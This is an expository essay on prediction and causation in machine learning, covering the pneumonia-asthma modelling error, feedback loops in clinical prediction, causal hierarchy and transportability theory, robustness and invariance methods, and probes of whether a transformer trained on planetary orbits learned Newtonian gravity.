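Changes in search behaviour made Google's flu model less accurate, but the model did little to cause them. A medical model can change the conditions its own accuracy depends on, because doctors act on its predictions. In the 1990s, several machine-learning programs trained on thousands of hospital records learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. The pattern was real, but a hospital that relied on it would have sent vulnerable patients home.

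### The records and the models

Pneumonia caused more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987. A team from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to identify patients who could safely stay at home, where treatment costs less and is usually more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals. Each record contained 46 facts about the patient, such as age, blood pressure and whether they had asthma. It also included whether the patient died in hospital, and about 11% did. The team fitted the models to 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

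The team used each model to pick out the patients most likely to survive, then counted how many of them died. For every model, fewer than 1.5% of the patients in the 30% rated safest died. The eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other across the whole range tested.

One of the eight methods produced if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes this method in detail. One rule classed patients under 23 with enough oxygen in their blood as low risk. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) later reported that the program had also produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. They attribute this to hospitals usually sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death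 rate was below average. The 46 facts recorded about each patient did not include treatment.

The neural network was the most accurate model, but the team considered it too risky to use on patients. It had almost certainly learned the asthma pattern too. They could have corrected that, for instance by retraining it without asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women also received extra care, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team instead chose logistic regression, which models the log-odds of an outcome as a weighted sum of the inputs. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

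The choice reduced accuracy only slightly on these records. Caruana and colleagues reported that the network's AUC was about 0.02 higher. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. On a different set of pneumonia records, the network's lead was much larger, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77.

### Reading the pattern off a graph

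Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients with a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here p is the predicted chance of death, and each fⱼ is a curve that a doctor can inspect. The second sum covers ten pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer. The model's AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the best of the unreadable methods tested. None of those methods was a neural network.

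Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the 1990s team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The predicted risk was also lower for patients who had no result for a common kidney test, probably because doctors don't order it for people who look healthy.

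The graphs made these patterns visible, but a reader had to know that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia to notice the error. Readers will therefore tend to catch only effects in a surprising direction. If extra care had halved the apparent danger of heart failure, the graph would still have shown a raised risk, and readers would have had no reason to object.

Once a doctor has spotted the asthma term, deleting it is easy. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes this as a conservative edit, because asthma should arguably raise the score. But deleting the term, or changing it to raise the score, would make the model safer and yet less accurate on an ordinary test, because the test patients came from the same hospitals, where asthma patients did die less often.

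Neural networks are easier to check now than they were in the 1990s. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict stroke patients' outcomes. They asked GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, to find problems using only the models' predictions. Eight of the flaws reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and GPT-6 Astra found this kind of flaw in 21 of 24 runs. A simple script found all eight, because Liu and Yang had given it a list of established risk factors and the direction of each one's effect. Either audit might have caught the asthma pattern, but both depend on medical knowledge.

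Liu and Yang also asked for relationships that a doctor would not expect, and checked them against patients who joined the same trial later. Of 601 such relationships, 11% also held in the later patients. This check is a sensible way to filter out noise, but it would have confirmed the asthma pattern, because later patients at the same hospitals would have received the same intensive care.

### What happens when a hospital acts on the score

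Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die if they receive intensive care and 20% die if they don't. Suppose also that 95% of them receive it, and that the two groups are equally ill to begin with. The records will then show

P(death | asthma) = 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.0575.

If 11% of other patients die, asthma appears to cut the risk almost in half. If the hospital then uses the model to send home everyone whose predicted risk is below 8%, the asthma patients go home without intensive care and 20% of them die. Out of 1,000 such patients, 200 die instead of about 58.

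The model correctly estimated the risk under the hospitals' old practice. To decide whom to send home, the hospital needed the risk under the new one:

P(death | asthma, do(no intensive care)) = 0.20.

Treatment is the hidden condition here, as the driver's shift was in the parcel example. But the delivery firm changed its rota for reasons unrelated to any prediction, whereas the hospital withdrew intensive care because of the model's prediction.

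Refitting the model on new records wouldn't permanently fix the problem. The records would show that 20% of asthma patients die, so the refitted model would rate them as high risk and the hospital would resume sending them to intensive care. Their death rate would then fall to 5%, the next refitted model would rate them as low risk, and the hospital would send them home again. Even the first correction would require someone to record deaths at home, and the 1990s database covered only hospital patients.

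The size of the real effect is unknown, because Caruana and colleagues don't report how many asthma patients received intensive care or how the others fared. Doctors may also have admitted asthma patients with milder pneumonia than they would accept in other patients. This would explain part of the pattern, because the admitted asthma patients would die less often even if intensive care did nothing for them.

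### Why more records of the same kind do not help

Data from a hundred times as many patients at the same hospitals would bring the estimate closer to 5.75%, which is the wrong number for this decision. Cooper and colleagues trained their network on samples of 100 to 6,000 patients and found little improvement beyond about 3,000. They concluded that adding similar patients, described by the same variables, was unlikely to make the network more accurate.

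Cooper and colleagues wrote that using the model to choose between home and hospital required assuming that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. Ambrosino and colleagues had made the same point two years earlier. The assumption fails for asthma patients, whose risk was low because they were in hospital. Researchers could find this general weakness by thinking about where the records came from, but they needed a readable rule to see which patients it would endanger.

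The team planned to use another set of records that included patients treated at home, and to fit models that accounted for where each patient was treated. A larger sample of such records can help, because the number the hospital needs is at least partly in the data.

### Accurate predictions that cause harm

If someone recorded the deaths at home, those records would contradict the pneumonia model's predictions. But other harmful predictions come true because doctors act on them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a hospital that withholds ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, from patients with a predicted survival below 10%. Patients who have had a stem-cell transplant may fall below that cutoff, lose access to the machine and die more often as a result. If the machine later improves enough to save them, the hospital's records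 will not show the improvement, because these patients no longer receive ECMO.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved that such a model can look better after a hospital adopts it. Their result covers a simple case with one yes-or-no feature of the patient, one treatment and one yes-or-no outcome. Before adopting the model, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold, which includes one group and excludes the other. The mix of patients stays the same.

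Their example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to treat fewer people, so it gives radiotherapy only to those with the best predicted survival, who are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half the patients have each type. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 60% of those with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones survive six months. Without it, the figures are 60% and 20%. The new policy halves survival among patients with fast-growing tumours, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the two groups.

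AUC can also rise when patients benefit. If a hospital had given no one a helpful treatment and then began giving it to patients with a good outlook, AUC would rise because those patients would do even better. To interpret the change, one has to know how doctors treated patients before.

Comparing predicted percentages with actual ones is more revealing, but has a similar limit. In the radiotherapy example, the model would predict 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% would survive. That gap should raise an alarm, but the predictions would also be wrong if the new policy had saved lives, so a gap alone doesn't show whether the policy did harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model whose percentages are right both before and after adoption has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where the change didn't affect outcomes.

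The asthma case falls outside this result because the hospitals already treated asthma patients differently from others. Its statistics would probably differ too. With the invented figures, asthma patients would go from being at lower risk than other patients to being at higher risk, so the model would rank the two groups in the wrong order and its AUC would tend to fall.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. That would slow the feedback, but the remaining data would include patients doctors treated despite a poor prediction, and those doctors may have had good reasons to expect these patients to do better.

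### When recording the treatment is enough

A statistician could reply that the remedy is to add the column missing from the pneumonia data. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes such a repair. Engineers add a feature closely correlated with asthma and retrain the model, which would then probably show that asthma raises the risk. In the invented hospital, a column for intensive care would be enough. An ordinary regression would learn both the 5% and the 20%, and a doctor considering sending a patient home would use the 20%.

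This works only if some asthma patients went without intensive care. Out of 1,000 patients, 50 would have gone without it and about 10 of those would have died, so the 95% confidence interval around the 20% death rate would run from roughly 9% to 31%. With 10,000 patients, it would narrow to about 16% to 24%. If the hospitals had given every asthma patient intensive care, the records could not show how many would have died without it, no matter how many records there were.

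The doctors' reasons matter too. Suppose they had withheld intensive care only from the mildest cases, 3% of whom died. The new column would then show deaths of 5% with intensive care and 3% without it, as if the treatment were harmful. The usual correction is to record how ill each patient was, s, and average over it:

P(death | asthma, do(no intensive care)) = Σ P(death | asthma, no intensive care, s) P(s | asthma).

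The formula is valid if s covers everything that affected both the doctors' choice and the patient's outcome, and if some patients at every level of s went untreated. Here the severe cases all received intensive care, so the second requirement fails. The first is harder to check, because the records don't show whether the doctors had a reason that nobody wrote down. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend predicting outcomes under a specified treatment only with large, good-quality trials, or with records that plausibly omit no such reason.

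So ordinary statistics can be enough once someone has chosen the right variables. In this case, choosing them required only knowledge of where hospitals sent asthma patients, not a theory of how asthma affects the lungs.

A trial can measure the harm even if no one has explained it. Cooper and colleagues thought it would be unethical to assign patients to home or hospital at random, but suggested randomly choosing which doctors could consult the model and then comparing the two groups' patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the same kind of trial.

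A trial needs far fewer patients to detect this error if its designers know which patients to compare. Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients have asthma and the model sends all of them home, with no effect on anyone else. The overall death rate would rise from 10.7% to 11.5%, and a trial would need about 30,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, even before allowing for differences between doctors. If its designers compared asthma patients separately, they would need only about 83 in each group, which would mean enrolling roughly 1,700 pneumonia patients per group.

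## Whether causal models carry over better to new settings

The pneumonia records were misleading because they described deaths under one hospital practice, while the decision depended on deaths under a different one. Researchers in causal inference claim that, in general, a model of what causes what will keep working in new settings where a model of associations fails. Several theorems support this claim, but on real data sets, models restricted to causes have mostly done worse than models that use all the available variables.

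### Two boxes with identical records

Two hypothetical boxes each have two lamps, X and Y, that reset once a minute. In the first box, a coin toss determines whether X lights, and Y then copies X nine times out of ten. In the second, the roles of X and Y are swapped. In either box, both lamps are lit 45% of the time, both are dark 45% of the time, and each of the two mismatches occurs 5% of the time, so no one can tell the boxes apart just by watching them, however long they watch.

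Now suppose someone forces X on, which is the intervention do(X=1). Y then lights nine times out of ten in the first box, but still lights half the time in the second, where X has no effect on Y.

| How often Y is lit | First box (X causes Y) | Second box (Y causes X) |
|---|---|---|
| when an observer sees X lit | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| when someone forces X on | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| when an observer sees X lit, after the coin changes | 0.90 | 0.50 |

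The last row is a distribution shift in which nobody touches the lamps. Suppose each coin wears down until it lights its lamp only 10% of the time. In the first box, X lights less often, but Y still copies it. In the second box, both lamps are lit 0.10 × 0.90 = 9% of the time and X alone is lit 0.90 × 0.10 = 9% of the time, so when X is lit, Y is now lit only half the time. When a cause becomes more or less common, we can still predict its effect from it as well as before, but our old predictions of the cause from the effect no longer hold. This is the main reason to expect causal models to be more robust.

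### The causal hierarchy theorem

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three layers, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) labels seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers questions such as what a symptom tells us about a disease. Doing covers questions such as whether taking an aspirin will cure my headache. Imagining covers what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Even a controlled experiment can't answer these last questions for an individual because, as *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) points out, nobody can re-run the trial on the treated patients without the drug.

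*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves the causal hierarchy theorem: complete knowledge of one of these layers almost never settles every question in the layer above. The exceptions require such exact coincidences among the probabilities that a model drawn at random has zero probability of being one. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves that the step from seeing to doing has no exceptions unless one adds assumptions.

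The theorem implies that some questions about doing stay open, but not necessarily all of them. It doesn't apply to a learner that can experiment, since forcing X on a few times would identify the box. It also doesn't limit prediction in an undisturbed box, where X predicts Y equally well whichever way the causation runs. The theorem applies equally to a human scientist who has the same records and makes no further assumptions.

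### Carrying a result from one population to another

With a diagram of causes, one can sometimes work out how a result from one place applies in another. Suppose a trial in one city finds that a drug cures 80% of patients under 60 and 50% of older ones. In that city 70% of patients are under 60, so the drug cures 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 71% overall. In a second city only 30% are under 60. If age is the only relevant difference between the cities, the cure rate there follows from

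P\*(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|do(x),z) P\*(z),

where z is the age group and the star marks the second city. The result is 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 59%, and nobody had to run a second trial.

The arithmetic is the same as for the parcels, but whether it is appropriate depends on the causal diagram. Suppose the records show whether patients wear reading glasses instead of how old they are, and the percentages are unchanged. The drug cures 80% of patients without glasses and 50% of those with them, and 30% of patients in the first city wear glasses. In the second city 70% do, but only because the council gives them away, and its patients are no older. Reweighting by glasses would again give 59%, but the correct answer is still 71%, because wearing glasses doesn't change how well the drug works. Since the percentages are the same in both cases, choosing the right calculation requires knowing why the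 cities differ.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, call this problem transportability. They draw a "selection diagram", a diagram of causes with extra markers on the variables that behave differently in the new population. The do-calculus, a set of algebraic rules for expressions containing do(x), then determines whether the result carries over and which measurements are needed from each population. This can all be done before collecting data. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) describes a test of this kind that is both sufficient and necessary for causal effects, so when the test fails, no other formula will work for that diagram. The test assumes the diagram is correct, so a missing marker will produce a wrong answer without warning.

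### What a robust agent must have learned

Transport theory describes what someone can do with a causal model, but it doesn't settle whether a system could manage without one, perhaps by using some other regularity that a neural network can exploit. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that under certain conditions, any agent that makes good decisions across a wide enough range of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of what generates its data.

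An agent here is any system that makes decisions based on what it observes, such as a program that classifies X-rays. Its regret is how much worse it does, on average, than the best possible policy. A shift is a change to one variable that doesn't depend on any of the others, such as fixing its value, adding a constant to it or switching yes and no. The agent has to cope with every such shift and every random mixture of them, but it is told which one has occurred.

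The lamps illustrate how the proof works. Suppose an agent bets on whether Y is lit without seeing either lamp, and wins 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A tester announces that she will force X on with probability p, and otherwise force Y off. Write q for P(Y=1|do(X=1)). Y will then be lit with probability pq, so the agent should bet on "lit" only when pq exceeds one half. In the first box, where q is 0.90, a perfect agent switches its bet at p = 0.56. In the second box, where q is 0.50, betting on "lit" is never better than betting on "unlit", even at p = 1. The tester can raise p until the bet changes and then calculate q = 1/(2p), which she could not learn by watching the lamps. Richens and Everitt use many such mixtures to recover the whole diagram, with its probabilities, for every variable that influences the agent's payoff, including variables it never observes.

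Real agents make mistakes, so a second theorem allows for some regret. If the betting agent may lose up to 0.02 per bet, it might switch anywhere between p = 0.544 and p = 0.567 in the first box, and the tester's estimate of q could be off by about 0.02. When the regret is small, the error grows in proportion to it. Weak causal links may be missing from the recovered diagram. A third theorem shows the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find decisions with low regret under all these shifts.

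The result holds only under demanding conditions. The agent must be robust to interventions on every variable in its environment, and nobody has shown that any deployed system comes close. Its best decision must depend on the state of the environment, and its decisions must not change that environment, which excludes most robots. The result also has finely balanced exceptions. For example, if a cause changes how widely an outcome varies but not its average, an agent that cares only about averages can safely ignore it. The assumption that the agent knows which shift has occurred makes the result stronger, because an agent that must work out the shift has a harder task and needs at least the same knowledge.

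"Learned" is also used in a weak sense here, meaning only that the agent's decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal model. This doesn't imply that a network stores such a model in a recognisable form or uses it, so researchers have to test that by experiment.

The theorem also doesn't require anyone to write down the causal model. It holds however the agent was trained, so an agent may learn everything from data, as long as the data and the learning method's built-in assumptions together determine the causal structure. Records from an undisturbed box don't determine it, but records from before and after the coin in the second box wore down would help. If a learner knows that something changed Y directly and sees X become rarer too, it can infer that Y influences X. Richens and Everitt's result therefore doesn't support the view that learned systems cannot be robust.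 It does rule out robustness to all these shifts for a system whose data and assumptions don't determine the direction of causation.

### Agents that pursue many goals

Later theorems relax some of these conditions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions do change their environment, such as a robot that handles tools in a factory.

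Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replaced the range of shifts with a range of goals. The laws of the environment stay fixed, and the agent has to achieve sequences of up to n subgoals. For each sequence, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. To extract what it knows, a tester offers it a choice of two goals and notes which one it pursues. Suppose a maintenance robot can either repair a machine itself or fetch an engineer. If it fetches the engineer, that suggests the repair was less likely to succeed. Let P be the true probability that an action in a given state leads to some next state. The tester can then obtain an estimate P̂ that satisfies

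|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 when n is 51 and 0.033 when n is 501. So an agent that manages long plans must have accurate information about what its actions do, even if it often fails. For rare events, however, the permitted error can be many times larger than P itself, and these events are often the ones that matter for safety.

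The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only goals for the very next step. Even perfect performance by such an agent reveals nothing useful about the probabilities, because the agent only has to pick the best action, not estimate how likely that action is to work. Most predictive models in hospitals and banks resemble this agent more than the planner.

Later work studied more realistic agents. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that cannot see the full state of their environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that are not told their task or environment. Such an agent can rely only on its own history, so any information it has about the world must be in its memory.

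### The search for stable relations

Well before these theorems, researchers tried to make models robust by looking for relations that stay the same across several data sets. In 2016 Jonas Peters and colleagues introduced invariant causal prediction. It tests every set of inputs, keeps the sets whose relation to the outcome is the same in all the training environments, and selects the inputs that appear in all of those sets. Under suitable conditions, the selected inputs are causes of the outcome. Testing every set is impractical for images with thousands of pixels, so in 2019 Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM). IRM trains a network to transform its inputs so that the same final predictor is the best one in every training environment.

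A popular test of such methods uses coloured handwritten digits. Researchers colour the digits so that colour predicts the correct label well in training, then reverse the association in the test. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that the baseline methods it tried were accurate when the association kept its direction but did poorly when it was reversed. Adding another training set with a weaker association in the usual direction did not fix this. Adding one with a reversed association brought accuracy in the worst setting much closer to that in the other settings. The researchers knew which change the extra data had to contain because they had coloured the digits themselves.

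In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the four inventors of IRM, published DomainBed, a standard comparison of methods for unfamiliar image domains. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that DomainBed covered 14 algorithms and seven data sets and showed that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. No method systematically outperformed ordinary training, which pools all the data and minimises the average error.

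Recent results are somewhat better for invariance methods, but not for IRM. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives results for PACS, a collection of art, cartoons, photographs and sketches in which models train on three styles and are tested on the fourth. Ordinary training averaged 83.8% and IRM 81.1%. IRM matched ordinary training on photographs but fell six points behind on sketches, the style least like the others. Fishr, a later method that makes the variance of the training signal similar across environments, reached 85.5%. GMoE, a network that sends different images through different specialised parts, scored highest at 87.3%. Some methods now beat ordinary training, but only by a few points, and the best of them does not depend on identifying causes.

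### Causal features on sixteen real tasks

These image experiments tested whether an algorithm could find causes, so flaws in the algorithms may have caused the failures. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, avoided this problem by choosing the causes themselves. They took 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each data set came in parts, such as different groups of patients, so they could train models on some parts and test them on another.

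The researchers drew on published studies and a medical practitioner's advice to sort the inputs, or features, of every task. A feature was "causal" if it almost certainly affected the outcome and the reverse was hard to argue. It was "arguably causal" if an effect was plausible or if the feature and the outcome might affect each other, and "anti-causal" if the outcome almost certainly affected it. For diabetes, 4 of the 25 features were causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Adding features such as obesity and diet brought the arguably causal set to 17. High blood pressure was anti-causal because diabetes raises the risk of it.

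The main comparison used 42,000 trained models. In all 16 tasks, the models with every feature were the most accurate, within the margin of error, on both familiar and new groups. Models with the arguably causal features came next, and those with only the strictly causal features came last. Accuracy also tended to fall less between familiar and new groups when models used every feature, and this difference was clear in seven tasks. Models with only causal features often did little more than predict the more common answer every time. This explains why their accuracy fell less in one task, predicting hospital deaths, since predictions that ignore the inputs stay the same when the inputs change.

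Other results support the same conclusion. In all five tasks with anti-causal features, adding those features to the causal ones improved accuracy on new groups, though they were almost useless alone. IRM and four related methods did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Algorithms that try to discover causes from data usually found none. When one did, for unemployment, it listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is a consequence of unemployment.

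The experiment is broad, and its conclusion held when Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models to check whether misclassified features could explain it. It is less informative about how much causal knowledge could ever help. In the diabetes task, every plotted accuracy for the new group lies between about 82% and 84%, even for a rule that ignores the patient, so no choice of features could have made much difference. Nastl and Hardt accept the theorems and doubt only that common data sets meet their assumptions. They suggest that causal methods may be useful for predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital, the problem where the asthma pattern appeared.

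### Large shifts and small ones

The theorems show that if a model uses all the causes of an outcome, and the way they produce it stays the same, then no other model has a smaller worst-case error over all possible interventions on the inputs. Nastl and Hardt instead measured accuracy on the particular groups in their data. A model with the smallest worst-case error can still be less accurate than another model in every ordinary case.

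Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, put numbers on the trade-off in a simplified model of skin cancer. Two causes add up, with some noise, to the severity of the disease, and severity then produces two symptoms, each with noise of its own. In a new population, both causes and the first symptom shift by an amount t, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The second symptom still depends on the disease as before. Models trained on the old population then have these average squared errors:

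| Shift t | All four features | Causes only | Causes and the stable symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The error with all features is 1/3 + t²/9, which has no upper limit as the shift t grows. But a model that uses only the causes does better than the full model only when the shift exceeds √6, or about 2.4 standard deviations. A model that drops just the unstable symptom does better once the shift exceeds √(3/2), or about 1.2. So the rule "use only causes" discards useful information, since a symptom may be stable. Knowing which relation will change is what protects the model.

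Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks where causal features had done worst. Many features that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal, such as place of birth in predicting income, were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most between groups, while for many non-causal features that relation hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues infer that the causal labels were wrong or that unrecorded causes affected the results. Either explanation would mean that the results don't count against the theory, but both problems are common in such data.

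They also ran a simulation in which models using causal features predicted better. The outcome was y = ax + s(b·r) plus noise, with s = 1 in training and s = −1 in the test, where x is the causal feature and r stands for the non-causal ones. A model that had learned to rely on r did badly once r's influence reversed. This confirms that unstable features are dangerous, but it is weak evidence about causes, because r, though labelled non-causal, helps to produce y in that equation. The reversal is also extreme. If x and r are unrelated, a model that uses r predicts better than one that uses only x until s falls below one half.

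Unrecorded causes also explain why a feature that doesn't affect the outcome can make a model more robust. Suppose the delivery firm had recorded whether each van's headlights were on. Headlights don't make parcels late, but they indicate the night shift, so a model with that column would have stayed accurate when the rota changed. Selecting only causes would have excluded the column. If a new law then required headlights by day, the column would lead to wrong predictions, and someone who knew why it had worked could anticipate this.

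Invariance tests can detect only the instabilities that appear in their data. In the skin cancer example, suppose the researchers have two training populations that differ only in the first cause. Every set of features that includes this cause will then pass the test, because nothing else has varied. Invariant causal prediction keeps only the first cause, since it is the one feature common to all these sets, and the error of a model based on it alone grows without limit as t increases. The method can't detect that the first symptom is unstable, because that symptom was stable in both training populations.

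Explicit causal structure seems to help most when the data are incomplete. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compared learned simulators with and without a causal diagram. With matched data and a full view of the environment, the two made similar errors in unfamiliar conditions. The diagram helped when part of the environment was hidden or its layout changed, but not when only the agents' behaviour changed.

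A few outcomes from the new population can partly serve the same purpose. Kostin and colleagues proved that someone who has both the all-feature model and the stable one can reliably pick the better of them with a number of new cases inversely proportional to the gap between their errors, and that no method can do fundamentally better. Choosing correctly after a shift of 1.3 standard deviations therefore takes roughly 40 times as many cases as after a shift of 3, though the gap is then so small that choosing the wrong model adds little error.

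## Planetary orbits: whether a network that predicts them learns gravity

Richens and Everitt proved that robust agents must have learned a causal model, but a network trained only to predict may never become robust in their sense. Planets are a good test of what such a network learns, because physicists know the right theory and can simulate as many solar systems as they like. The network could learn either Kepler's ellipses or the gravity from which Newton derived them. A network that had learned gravity would have a world model, an internal representation of the states and laws that generate its data.

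### A very accurate predictor

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on ten million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The network learned to predict the next position of these bodies from their earlier positions, given at intervals of either a week or six months. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a word, so the network chose a planet's next position much as a language model chooses the next word.

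The network's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means that they account for all the variation in the true positions. One step ahead, assuming that a planet stays where it is gave an average squared error about 6,000 times larger than the network's. A hundred steps ahead, the error was about 1,000 times larger.

This accuracy doesn't show that the network had learned gravity. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so every planet stayed on a fixed ellipse. A network that had learned only to continue ellipses would have scored just as well.

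### The inductive bias probe

To tell the possibilities apart, Vafa and colleagues tested the network's inductive bias, meaning the kinds of pattern it tends to follow when it generalizes. They gave it a few examples of a new task and examined its predictions for the remaining cases. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's future depends on its state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, its predictions on the new task should therefore depend on the state.

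The researchers first invented a quantity that depended only on the state, namely a random weighted sum of its components, and labelled 100 examples with it. They then fine-tuned a copy of the network, which means that they trained it a little further on these examples, and had it predict the quantity for other orbits. They did this 100 times, with a new quantity and a fresh copy each time. Write m_D(x) for the prediction that the copy trained on dataset D makes for input x. The similarity of two inputs is then

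I(x, x′) = −E[(m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²],

where E is the average over the 100 datasets. The value is close to zero when the copies treat two inputs alike, and strongly negative when they treat them differently.

Even a perfect physicist would have to guess with only 100 examples, so Vafa and colleagues compared the network with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state directly and learns from the same labels. If the network also extrapolates from the state, the similarity between its predictions for any two planets should match the oracle's, and plotting one against the other should give a diagonal line. The plot was far from diagonal. The network often made similar predictions for planets in very different states, and different predictions for planets in nearly the same state.

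The oracle may have had an unfair advantage because it received each planet's mass. Nobody could work that out from the positions, since a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit. Vafa and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of comparable mass, whose movements around their common centre reveal both masses. They also gave the network two labelled points from every sequence it had to complete. The network still matched the oracle poorly.

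### Forces that follow no law

In a more direct test, the researchers fine-tuned the network to predict the force itself. Newton's law gives this as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They used the planets of our solar system and gave the network the true force at 1% of the points. They scaled the forces so that the largest on each planet was 1, which removes the masses from the problem. The network predicted the force poorly at the other points, whereas an oracle that copied from the two most similar known states did well.

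They next fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force in thousands of other systems. They then ran a symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions. One search returned F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. Another returned F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The researchers ran the search on five samples, which they call galaxies, and got a different formula for each. When they used the oracle's predictions instead, the search found Newton's law every time.

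Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it built a different law for each sample. But the five galaxies were random draws from one pool of test points, and a network with a single stable law, even a wrong one, should have produced roughly the same formula each time. More likely, no short formula describes the network's predictions, and the search fitted different chance patterns in each draw. Either way, the network had no general law of force to apply.

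The researchers also ran a small test on three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a star, with the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the other 440 forces. In the prompt, the forces were labeled "outcomes" with no explanation. Most answers were poor, although the solution is short. Multiplying any known force by the squared distance from the star gives almost the same number, which is enough to calculate the missing forces.

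### Legal moves without the board

The same probe gave similar results for two simpler worlds. In the first, a walker moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions. The second is Othello, in which two players take turns placing tiles on a 64-square board. In both worlds, the network is given only the moves, and the researchers assigned each state a random yes-or-no label. Two sequences that lead to the same state should get the same prediction, and sequences that lead to different states should often get different ones. In both score columns of the table, 0 means no better than an uninformative model and 1 means perfect.

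| World and network | Legal top predictions | Treats the same state alike | Tells different states apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, transformer | 100% | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Line, LSTM (an older design) | 100% | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Othello, transformer | 99.9% | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Othello, LSTM | 99.6% | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Othello, transformer that had seen no games | – | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Training on 20 million games taught the transformer to play legally, but it did not raise either of its Othello scores. The networks tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to draw the board, the drawing often had wrong tiles but still allowed exactly the right set of legal moves. This is understandable, since predicting the next move had never required more information about the board than that.

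The networks had still learned a lot about the board. The transformer trained on games could tell which player had more tiles 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one not trained on games. A poor score on the probe therefore means that a network does not rely on the state when examples are scarce, though it may still have learned something about the state.

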